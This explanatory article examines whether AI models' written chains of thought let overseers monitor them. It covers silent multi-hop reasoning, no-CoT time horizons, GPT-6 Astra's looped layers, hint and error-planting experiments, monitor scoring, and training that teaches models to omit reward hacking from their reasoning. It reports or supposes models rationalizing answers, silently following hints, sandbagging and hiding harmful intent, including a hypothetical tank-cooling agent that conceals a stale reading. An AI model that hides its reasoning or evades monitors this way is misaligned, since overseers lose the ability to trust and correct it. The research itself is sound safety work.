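The last row is the most convincing. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama invented facts, such as that a fictional person named Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and relied on the model already knowing who created Scala. No document in pretraining can have stated who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite language, so the model could not have memorized the answer. The researchers used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the facts it needed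 from pretraining. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, it knew both for roughly 0.99 × 0.65, or 64 percent, of the questions. It answered 20 percent correctly, so it combined the facts in a little under a third of the cases where it could have.

The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning because, when Russ and Showing appear in one document, the model can learn a direct association between them and skip Hay. When the facts are in the prompt, the model has to combine them without needing to recall either from memory.

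Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on separate facts teaches a model to output "Hay" after "Russ", and to find Showing when given "Hay" as input, but doesn't make the two internal representations of "Hay" compatible. Writing the name down fixes this because the output token becomes an input. It is less clear why the same mismatch didn't stop the model from getting from Nadia to Scala's creator. Perhaps the word "Scala" appears in so many ways in pretraining that its representations are more interchangeable, but the researchers leave the question open.

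Newer evidence also suggests that models join facts better when they learned them in the ordinary way. In the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 could often add a number to Mozart's age at death without writing the age down. The second step in this task is arithmetic rather than another recall, but the intermediate value is still unwritten. Balesni and colleagues also cite research that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both two-hop circuits and shortcuts that skip the bridge entity.

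Failures on trivia are also less reassuring than they look because, as Balesni and colleagues note, most of the relevant facts may already be in the model's context in the situations that worry safety researchers, such as a model working out how to exploit a flawed reward. In the forged receipt example, one receipt has a higher number than another but an earlier date. Both facts are in the prompt, and models can combine facts in the prompt without writing.

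### From hops to minutes

Few real problems divide neatly into hops. The no-CoT time horizon instead measures unwritten reasoning by how long tasks take humans. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced time horizons in 2025 for software tasks, on which models could write as much as they liked. The main results for the no-CoT version so far are for contest mathematics.

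Evaluators first need to know how long each problem takes a person. They can time people directly or, with less effort, estimate from what is known about the contest. The AIME, an American contest for strong school students, allows three hours for 15 problems, or an average of 12 minutes each, while the International Mathematical Olympiad allows an average of 90 minutes per problem. Such estimates are rough. If every problem really takes half as long as the evaluators assumed, every model's horizon halves too, but the ratio between two models stays the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons in minutes.

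Evaluators next have to stop the model from writing down its reasoning. Turning off the reasoning setting is not always enough, because the model may work through the problem in its answer instead. Discarding the attempts where this happens can inflate the score, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in the filler experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, where the remaining attempts were mostly on easy problems. Counting them as wrong can make the score too low. For example, if a model writes out its reasoning on 8 percent of attempts and would have solved half of those silently, its score is 4 percentage points too low.

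Finally, the evaluators fit a curve to the results. The usual choice is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a problem takes a person, the model's chance of solving it is

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × log₂(H ÷ t))),

where H is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and p is exactly one half. The fit picks the H and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

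Suppose b is 1. A model with a horizon of 40 minutes then solves 88 percent of ten-minute problems, half of 40-minute problems and 12 percent of 160-minute problems. A model with a horizon of 6 minutes solves 32 percent of the ten-minute problems and 6 percent of the 40-minute ones. Each model therefore solves some problems longer than its horizon and fails some shorter ones.

### Astra's forty minutes

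In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve contest problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. No model the Institute had tested earlier could solve problems that take longer than 6 minutes.

The Institute's first estimate of the horizon was somewhat lower, at about 30 minutes. It appeared in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published when it released Astra in September. The Institute had little time for testing and cautioned that contamination might have inflated the figure. Astra's training data might have included the test problems or their solutions, so some answers could have come from memory rather than reasoning.

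*Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis of the system card published in September 2026, takes the contamination warning seriously. The author would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. The author doubts that ordinary progress can explain a horizon of 30 minutes and hopes that contamination is the reason.

To estimate how much contamination would explain the jump, suppose the model has memorized a share c of the problems of some length and solves the others with its true probability p. Its measured success rate is then c + (1 − c) × p. A model with a true horizon of 6 minutes would solve 6 percent of 40-minute problems on the curve above, so to reach 50 percent it would need to have memorized about 47 percent of them. With a true horizon of 15 minutes, it would need to have memorized 38 percent. A few leaked problems couldn't account for the whole jump,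 but a leak of the full test set could. Such a leak is possible because contests publish their problems and solutions, and people discuss them online for years.

The higher figure in December is not enough evidence on its own, because a second test on leaked problems would have the same flaw as the first. Better evidence would come from problems written after Astra's training ended, or from old problems with the numbers changed. When Liu and colleagues changed the numbers in grade-school problems, their model still gave the old answer to about a third of them. Outsiders can't run this check on Astra because OpenAI has not released the mode without reasoning to the public.

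The November study by Pachocki and colleagues and a December analysis on the forum LessWrong also give some support for a large increase. Both relate how much a model can work out without writing to a property of the model that evaluators measure on ordinary text.

### Better prediction of text

That property is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ n) × sum over all tokens of log p(token | the tokens before it)).

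If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Researchers calculate perplexity for the base model, the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning has taught it to write long chains of thought.

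Pachocki and colleagues used two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes. The two abilities depend on different parts of training. Lower perplexity in the base model was associated with better reasoning without a chain of thought, as were some changes to the architecture. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but base their forecast that monitorability will decline on them.

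There is good reason to expect silent reasoning to improve as perplexity falls, because pretraining trains models to answer without writing. When a textbook's answer key lists "42" with no working, the model can predict that token only by remembering it or by computing it within the forward pass. The same applies whenever an author skips a step that seems obvious. Most tokens don't require this, but as a model gets better at spelling, grammar and common facts, more of what remains to be learned is presumably reasoning that the author left out. If this explanation is right, developers can improve silent reasoning just by continuing to improve pretraining.

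draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading developers to publish their perplexities together with their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done. The post also argues that changes to the architecture can raise silent ability further. This matters if developers agree to limit how good their models get at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would probably slow one source of silent reasoning, but developers could still increase it through the architecture.

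To separate the two effects, draganover fitted the trend without Astra. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model seem close to the line. With Astra left out of the fit, it landed about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra landed about 8 above on another. These figures come secondhand from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical AI-written digest of the post, so they deserve some caution.

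Including one model in the fit could hide such a gap. Suppose four models have evenly spaced improvements in perplexity and horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes. The trend predicts 16 minutes for a fifth model at the next step. If that model actually reaches 64 minutes and we include it in the fit, the line becomes steeper and predicts about 37 minutes. The model's horizon is then less than twice the prediction instead of four times as high. The last point in a series always pulls the line towards itself like this, so leaving it out is the right way to test whether it continues an earlier trend.

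The number of standard deviations is harder to interpret because it depends on how closely the earlier models followed their trend line, and there are few of them. If they happened to scatter by only 2 percentage points, a gap of 13.2 points would be 6.6 standard deviations. According to Barlark, draganover also puts the horizon of an internal OpenAI model at 25 minutes, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes. That range contains both of the Institute's estimates for Astra, though the internal model may not be Astra. If a single horizon is that uncertain, small departures from a trend are uncertain too. A departure as large as Astra's still needs an explanation, and its architecture is an obvious candidate.

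### Running the same layers again

Two days before Astra's release, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the model uses recurrent depth, the looped design in which a block of layers runs several times before the model writes a token. If a layers come before the block, k are in it and c come after, and the model runs the block r times, then

layers in sequence for each token = a + r × k + c.

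If the middle 40 layers of the earlier 94-layer model form the block, running the block twice gives 27 + 2 × 40 + 27 = 134 layers in sequence. Running it eight times gives 374, about four times the original depth. This adds no parameters, because every run uses the same ones, but the model does more computation and can chain more steps together before it has to write.

Looping also removes a restriction that matters for two-hop questions. An ordinary transformer that identifies the bridge entity only at layer 60 can't use a fact stored at layer 30. If both layers are in the repeated block, the model reaches layer 30 again on the next run and could look the fact up then. More generally, looping lets an unwritten conclusion go back to earlier layers, which otherwise requires writing a token. A looped model doesn't necessarily learn to use this, as the fine-tuning experiments on fact order illustrate.

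The change is therefore more serious the more runs there are. Running part of the model twice is much like adding some layers. If that part ran a hundred times before each token, the model could do a great deal of serial reasoning that no one can read, and the case for relying on the chain of thought would be much weaker.

### The dispute over Astra

The first reactions were alarmed. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, said the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. "Neuralese" is the field's nickname for reasoning that stays in activations and never becomes text. Greenblatt mainly worried that developers would increase the number of loops until models reasoned almost entirely without writing.

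OpenAI answered that the effect is small so far, and Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4's depth reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, first called the reports very bad if true, but later described the change as only a minor increase in depth.

OpenAI agrees that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability there and had earlier co-written the two-hop study, attributed this to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki gave three causes. Models now do more of their reasoning while communicating with people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They have also become better at managing their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter when they answer without written reasoning.

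Some independent commentators agree that looping isn't why Astra's chains of thought are short. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese translation of *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), Raschka thinks that a more capable model needs to write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. In OpenAI's previous generation, the smaller Luna model used 80 percent more tokens than Sol to get similar results, and nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

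This explains short chains of thought well, but it is less relevant to the time horizon, which evaluators measure without a chain of thought. A model could stop making careless errors in its written reasoning but get no better at solving problems without it. Astra seems to have improved at both.

There are several reasons to doubt OpenAI's account. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitorability fell by more than past trends would suggest, and that apparently nobody predicted a fall of this size. The November study from OpenAI's own researchers lists architectural changes among the things that improve silent reasoning, which is at least in tension with the claim that they hardly matter here. draganover's fit without Astra also gives reason for doubt. And GPT-4 is an old baseline, so comparing against it doesn't rule out the recent doubling or tripling of depth that Sheffield and colleagues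 consider possible.

None of this shows that looping caused the jump. Doubling or tripling the depth would not necessarily make the horizon almost seven times as long, and nobody knows how layers convert into minutes of human work. A better mix of pretraining data might raise mathematical ability by more than it lowers average perplexity, which would also put Astra above the line. Leaked test problems would have the same effect if the fit used those problems.

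The two explanations also overlap more than the dispute suggests, because looping can make a model better at predicting text. Part of its effect on silent reasoning would then show up as lower perplexity, and someone reading a graph would attribute that part to "intelligence". To measure the whole effect, a developer would have to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare their horizons. To find out whether looping does anything beyond improving prediction, it would have to compare models with equal perplexity. OpenAI could make both comparisons, but outsiders don't even know how many loops Astra uses. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on how monitorable their models are.

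Even people who accept OpenAI's account of Astra worry about what comes next. If a few extra loops improve a model with little extra computation, more loops may improve it further, and a company that doesn't add them could fall behind one that does. Pachocki said he was speaking up partly to prevent a race in which competitors abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believe OpenAI already has. The system card includes a commitment not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model is aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit.

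### Solving problems and holding information

A long no-CoT horizon shows that a model can do a lot of work without writing, but not that it did any particular piece of work silently or that it knows something it has not mentioned. Astra might be able to solve a 40-minute problem silently and still write out every step when allowed to, as models often do on problems they could solve without writing. Its mathematics score is also very weak evidence about whether it noticed a forged receipt.

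A short horizon is not very reassuring either. Recognizing an odd typeface may take only a glance, so a model that needs written reasoning for any problem over a minute long can still hold that observation in its activations and let it influence the verdict. Its horizon would not reveal this. The hint experiments are an example, because copying an answer from the prompt without mentioning its source takes almost no computation.

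The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps of reasoning a model needs. A student may spend most of 40 minutes trying approaches that fail, or doing arithmetic slowly and then checking it. A transformer can consider many approaches at once and may recognize the right one from similar problems in its training data, so it may need only a short chain of dependent steps. Other tasks might be harder for the model, such as keeping track of a long sequence of changes to a computer system, which could be tedious but easy for a person with a notepad and very hard for a model that can't write. This is a reason not to read Astra's mathematics result as "40 minutes of secret planning". The result also could not substitute for the Institute's tests of how monitorable Astra is as an agent, which the Institute had not been able to complete in September.

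The no-CoT horizon could underestimate what a model can do while hiding its purpose, because evaluators measure it without letting the model write anything. A model that can write could put the harmless calculations that a task requires in its text and keep only its reason for doing them in its activations. OpenAI comes close to treating the horizon as a limit on what a model can hide when it reasons, in the system card, that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely confined to harmful tasks that need no chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects with the example of someone who plots a revolution while keeping a notebook that the secret police will read. The plotter never writes down the plan, but can still use the notebook for train schedules and the price of eggs.

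## Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

Even if models get better at reasoning silently, some tasks will still be too hard to do that way. A model can complete these tasks only by writing down intermediate results and working from them. This is the best argument that written reasoning lets people read what a model knows.

On this view, the hint experiments were not a good test. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* pointed out that they involve so little hidden reasoning that it easily fits into one forward pass. The commenter was more hopeful about cases like a model that fakes good behavior. Such a model has to work out that complying in training will keep developers from changing it, then what that lets it do once people are using it, and then how to act without getting caught.

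There is also a theoretical reason to expect planning to require writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve the general problem of planning a sequence of actions in an uncertain environment. But that result is about problems of growing size, so a model might still work out a three-step plan in one forward pass, or remember it from its training data.

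### Working out an answer or justifying one

The reasoning a model writes out on a hard question may not have produced its answer. Researchers distinguish chain of thought as computation, where the model works out its answer in the text, from chain of thought as rationalization, where it defends an answer it already has. A transcript from Claude Opus 4.8 shows an unusually open case of rationalization, in which the model concluded that the answer should be A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The two are usually hard to tell apart by reading, so researchers remove or alter the text and check whether the answer changes.

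He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved a bound on what can survive removal. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it, and a single forward pass is such a circuit. Suppose a model writes its reasoning, and someone replaces all of it with dots before the model answers. Whatever the model worked out in writing is gone, so

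accuracy after erasing ≤ ceiling

accuracy lost by erasing ≥ accuracy with the reasoning − ceiling.

If a model scores 90 percent on a task where the ceiling without written reasoning is 20 percent, erasing its reasoning must lower its score by at least 70 points, however its developer trained it. The reasoning can't all have been rationalization, because a model that had its answers before it wrote could still give them after the reasoning was erased. But nobody knows the ceiling for most real tasks. The ceiling also depends on the depth and size of the circuit, so for a large model it may be close to 100 percent on any problem of practical length.

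He and colleagues therefore began with a puzzle for which they could calculate the limit of what a model can do without writing. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the model has to name the final one after a list of random rotations. Even if the model combined neighboring rotations in pairs, longer lists would take more rounds, and the depth of a forward pass is fixed. Small transformers trained to write down every intermediate orientation were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. With filler, random tokens or a template in place of the writing, they scored between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as guessing among 60 options.

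Transformers trained to do the puzzle silently could track about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A four-layer model that wrote down only some of the orientations did no better than guessing, even though it should have had enough depth to do several rotations between written orientations. Training apparently didn't produce a solution that the architecture allows. A model's failure to do a task silently may therefore reflect its training rather than a limit on every model of its size.

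The same caution applies to larger models. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62 percent of puzzles with four rotations, while no Qwen3 model solved more than 3 percent without reasoning. But the models did just as badly without reasoning on two easier versions of the puzzle, which a shallow circuit can solve perfectly, so they needed to write even when the task did not require it.

On competition mathematics, where the ceiling is unknown, erasing the reasoning cost four open-weight models between 52 and 82 percentage points. He and colleagues also kept only the first part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from the 2024 AIME and made it answer:

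| Reasoning kept | Correct answers | Problems where the kept text already states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 13% | 16% |
| First half | 33% | 38% |
| First three quarters | 60% | 68% |

The two columns rise together, so there is no sign that many answers were already determined inside the model well before it wrote them, as they were for R1 on MMLU. This is good evidence that on hard problems the model works out the answer in the text, where a reader can see it.

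Written reasoning is weaker evidence about the steps that led to an answer than about the answer itself. Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the model only has to find the sentence that states the answer. To learn whether a particular step mattered, researchers have to change it before the model finishes reasoning.

### Planting an error

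In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had answered correctly, altered one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. In one example, someone buys 3 more apples in the original step, for a total of 8, and 7 more in the altered step, for a total of 12. The model can continue to 8 without mentioning the change, object that the number in the problem is 3, or accept 12, and the altered text has determined the answer only if the model accepts 12.

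The researchers used grade-school word problems (GSM8K), MMLU questions and a mixed set of harder puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). The last three columns give the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma's accuracy without errors | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7B model distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
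| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the text determined the answer more often on the sets that Gemma found harder. The 40.9 percent figure is probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes misread answers that were words or letters. In a small random sample that two people checked by hand, the sets kept the same order, with rates of 0 percent on GSM8K, 15 percent on MMLU and 24 percent on BIG-Bench Hard.

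The researchers also used different kinds of errors, changing numbers in GSM8K and inserting false claims in the other two sets. They therefore changed numbers in one of the harder sets too, which contains long arithmetic expressions. Gemma followed 64.5 percent of these errors, compared with 3.9 percent on GSM8K. When the altered number was off by only one, Gemma still followed 68.1 percent of the errors.

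Jia and Mu conclude from a regression that difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 percent. This split is hard to believe because the regression's hardest category contained only altered numbers, so it could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error there. When the researchers inserted false claims into the same arithmetic problems, Gemma followed just 18.6 percent of them. An error seems to matter most when the problem is hard and the model needs the altered value for its next step.

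Jia and Mu attribute the low rates for the model distilled from R1 to a habit of checking that it learned from reasoning training. The rates are only weak evidence that reasoning models depend less on what they write, because Jia and Mu planted the errors in the numbered steps that the model writes after its private reasoning has ended. By then the model could already have worked out the answer, so ignoring an error in those steps shows little about whether it depends on the private reasoning.

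The study also used probes on Gemma's activations around the altered step to predict whether the model would follow the error, with 86 percent accuracy at the best layer. Pushing the activations along one of the probe directions had no effect, and pushing along eight at once changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error. An earlier version of the probes sorted the three reactions with 99.9 percent accuracy, but it was detecting which kind of error the researchers had planted. With better labels, the accuracy fell to 75 percent.

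These probes predict how the model will react. They don't show whether it still represents the correct total of 8 while it writes 12, which someone trying to elicit its knowledge would want to know. The experiment as a whole tests whether the answer depends on the text, and Jia and Mu say that it doesn't test whether the text matches the computation inside the model. Gemma's reasoning on an easy problem may accurately describe what it computed even if it would have reached the answer without writing anything out.

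For the same reason, their conclusion about monitoring seems too pessimistic. They argue that the text carries no signal on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks the error spreads before a monitor can step in. This is a problem for a monitor that has to stop the model partway. But the spread of the error helps someone who wants to know why the model reached a wrong answer, because they can find the wrong step in the text that led to it.

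### Hints that take work to decode

To test whether a model will hide something it relied on, which erasing text and planting errors don't do, researchers went back to hints and made them harder to use. Instead of giving the letter directly, a hint might state that the answer is (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, and the hint points to C. A model has to do this arithmetic to follow the hint, and if it can't do it silently, the arithmetic has to appear in the text.

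Emmons and colleagues had found this pattern in Gemini models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated their experiment with eleven models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer correctly by itself. When hints had to be decoded instead of copied, the rate at which models silently followed them fell nearly to the rate at which they picked the same wrong answer with no hint. The largest gap between the two rates was 5 percentage points, for Qwen3-32B. When models did follow such a hint, they generally wrote out the decoding.

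This fits the necessity argument, but models seldom followed the harder hints at all, openly or silently. As Dhoot acknowledges, they may have been unable to decode the hints silently, or they may simply tend to use hints less when decoding them takes effort.

Dhoot therefore measured how much each model needed to write:

decode-necessity = accuracy at decoding with reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

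If a model decodes 98 percent of hints with reasoning and 30 percent without, its decode-necessity is 0.68. Nearly every model could decode nearly every hint with reasoning, so their scores differed because of how many hints they could decode without it. Most models needed to write to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Small logic puzzles required writing for gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B, though most models could solve them without it. Testing one model therefore doesn't establish that a task forces a different model, or a later version of the same one, to write.

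The models did not hide their use of a hint more often when they could decode it silently. The share of cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it stayed below 30 percent for every combination of model and hint, and it had little or no relation to decode-necessity. Much of the readability in this experiment therefore came from a habit of writing things down rather than from necessity. Dhoot suspects that the habit comes from later stages of training and warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

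### Scoring a reader of the text

Hints are only one way to test whether someone can learn about a model from its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which the company introduced in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each, a second model acts as a monitor and tries to predict something about the first. There are three types:

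- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behavior.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions. Experts list the routes, for example the theorems that could prove a result, and the monitor has to say which one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use something the researchers can check in the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and ask the monitor to predict it.

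The score is called g-mean², because it is the square of a geometric mean:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the programs that cheat and clears 80 percent of the honest ones. Its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every program catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that never flags anything also scores zero. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, if 5 percent of programs cheat, a monitor that labels every program honest is right 95 percent of the time.

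Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its score is high. If 10 of every 1,000 programs cheat, the monitor with a score of 0.72 flags 9 of them, along with 198 that don't cheat.

Most of the reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the actions and final outputs. It also improved more when it reasoned for longer itself. Monitorability scores rose as models wrote longer reasoning, but were very low on one test of sycophancy. The necessity argument could explain the low scores, since agreeing with a user takes hardly any computation.

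To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasons for longer can often match a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation, and any small loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model clearly did not fit the trend, which makes the trend less certain. Reinforcement learning made little difference to monitorability, which rose early in two large training runs and then stayed roughly level.

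One apparent exception turned out to be an error of measurement. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the score seemed to fall late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to chance. An intervention test runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and estimates the effect as

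effect = rate of the behavior with the change − rate without it.

The researchers had kept every problem where this estimate was above zero. If a change has no real effect, the estimate will still be positive about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that does not exist. By the later training steps the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so most of the remaining cases were noise.

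They now use 18 of the 30 runs on each side to decide whether to keep a problem and the other 12 to compute the score. They keep a problem only if the effect exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. For example, an increase from 5 of the 18 runs must reach at least 11. The new rule removes the false decline but also excludes many weak influences, including those that nudge a model slightly at every sentence. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score with a different rule for which cases count, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

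Guan and colleagues prefer monitorability to faithfulness because a monitor can fill some gaps in a model's written reasoning. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then incomplete, but any monitor that can calculate 2 × 2 can still follow it.

### The out-of-date reading

Now suppose that only the model knows it. An agent controls the cooling of a chemical tank that must stay below 80°C. The sensor reads 62°C and the tank warms by half a degree a minute, so the agent writes

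(80 − 62) ÷ 0.5 = 36 minutes

and schedules the cooling to start in 30 minutes. Imagine that the full calculation is much longer, with heat from neighboring tanks and changes in pressure, so that the agent could not do it silently. It writes out every step and every step is correct. But the reading is 40 minutes old. At half a degree a minute, the tank has warmed by another 20 degrees and is already at 82°C. The agent has registered the reading's age and never mentions it.

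This agent would pass the tests of necessity. If researchers erased its calculation, it could not produce a schedule, and if they changed the rate of warming partway through, the schedule would change too. The agent depends on the text, but the text omits the fact that an overseer most needs. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that selecting cases where the text matters doesn't guarantee that the model has written down all the relevant computation.

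An intervention test might not reveal the problem either. Researchers could run the agent with a fresh reading and with an old one, but if it ignores the age and produces the same schedule both times, the effect is zero and the score doesn't reflect the problem. An outcome-property test would do better, because the monitor would have to judge whether the plan relies on an out-of-date reading. If the monitor can see when the reading was taken, it can work this out without the agent's help, as with 2 × 2 = 4. But if the agent has inferred the age from a pattern in the data that people don't understand, the monitor has only the text, which doesn't mention the age, as in the case of the guarded diamond.

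The necessity argument does cover some facts of this kind. An agent that wanted the right schedule would have to add 20 degrees to the reading before it began, and in a long calculation that correction would probably appear in the text. But the argument guarantees only that the model writes some of what it needs for the task it is actually carrying out. An agent that doesn't care about the reading's age can leave it out without any extra step. So can an agent that wants the tank to overheat, since choosing an old reading over a new one takes a single comparison and all the arithmetic after that can be correct.

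An overseer could also ask the agent about the reading afterwards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", while leaving the original reasoning in view. This improved the monitor's predictions, especially when the models had first reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the answers and not the reasoning behind them, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers. But the overseer has to know which question to ask. The agent could also decide whether to answer truthfully without writing anything first, because a question about the reading's age is easy even if the original calculation was hard.

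## What training does to the written reasoning

If models write much of their reasoning down out of habit, as Dhoot's experiment suggests, then training can strengthen that habit or remove it.

### When the text earns a grade

In outcome-based training, the reward depends only on the answer. If a grader scores the reasoning too, the reward becomes

reward = R(x, y) + w × S(x, z),

where R scores the answer y to problem x, S scores the chain of thought z, and w determines how much the text counts. The grader can judge only the text, not what the model knew when it wrote it. This puts the model in the position of the reporter in ELK, whose training can't favor the direct translator over the human simulator. A chain of thought has one advantage over a reporter's answer. On a hard task the model still needs the text to reach a good result, so it can't write purely for the grader.

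Baker and colleagues (2025) showed in *CoT Monitoring* that penalizing unwanted content in the reasoning can teach a model to omit it while the behavior continues. But grading the reasoning does not always do harm. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* relates the outcome to how the reward for the reasoning fits with the reward for the final answer. If a grader rewards correct intermediate sums, for example, the model has to do arithmetic that also helps it get the answer right. Problems are more likely when the behavior that earns the answer reward requires reasoning that lowers the reasoning reward. The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks, one about backdoors in code and one about tracking coin flips. Their classification of the reward pairs predicted how well a monitor could read the resulting text.

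Google measured this effect in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model and in which the grader could see the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The share of reward hacks (solutions that exploit a flaw in the scoring) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions also rose by 26 percent. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that letting the grader see the reasoning caused the change, though there was only one small run of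 each kind.

### Grading by accident

OpenAI has committed to not directly grading the reasoning of its frontier models, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done this with several recent models. In part of their reinforcement learning, the language models that scored transcripts could see the chains of thought. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such errors and ran it over past training. It shared a draft of its findings with outside safety researchers, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review discusses two of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

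OpenAI's main checks for damage were to compare graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and to track the models' scores on its monitorability tests. It found no clear difference in the rewards the graders gave, and the scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected. This is better evidence than the fairly constant scores, but OpenAI did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

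These checks make a large effect unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against a small one, because two graders with slightly different instructions disagree anyway. Redwood Research supposes that such graders might differ on 3 percent of transcripts. The comparison could then easily miss a further 1 percent of scores that changed because the grader had read the reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's transcripts, so the reasoning could have influenced the reward in

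0.01 × 0.015 = 0.00015,

or 1.5 in every 10,000 transcripts. That sounds negligible, but frontier training runs are enormous. If this one involved ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood Research's guess, then 1.5 billion tokens would have carried the unwanted pressure. That may be more reinforcement learning than researchers have used in almost any experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

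The monitorability tests could also miss the kind of loss that matters most. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of the graded transcripts the model mentioned wanting power for itself, and the grader lowered the transcript's score each time. The model might learn to stop mentioning it and otherwise write as before. Tests of whether a monitor can spot a hint or a cheating program would give the same score. Redwood Research offers this only as a possibility that the public evidence doesn't rule out. OpenAI's staff told the reviewers they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

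OpenAI has a partial answer to both problems. It ran experiments in which it graded reasoning during training, and all but one of them exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any released model did. The grading did not substantially change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties. But a rare remark about the model's own goals could disappear at a different rate from a confident tone, and OpenAI did not test for that.

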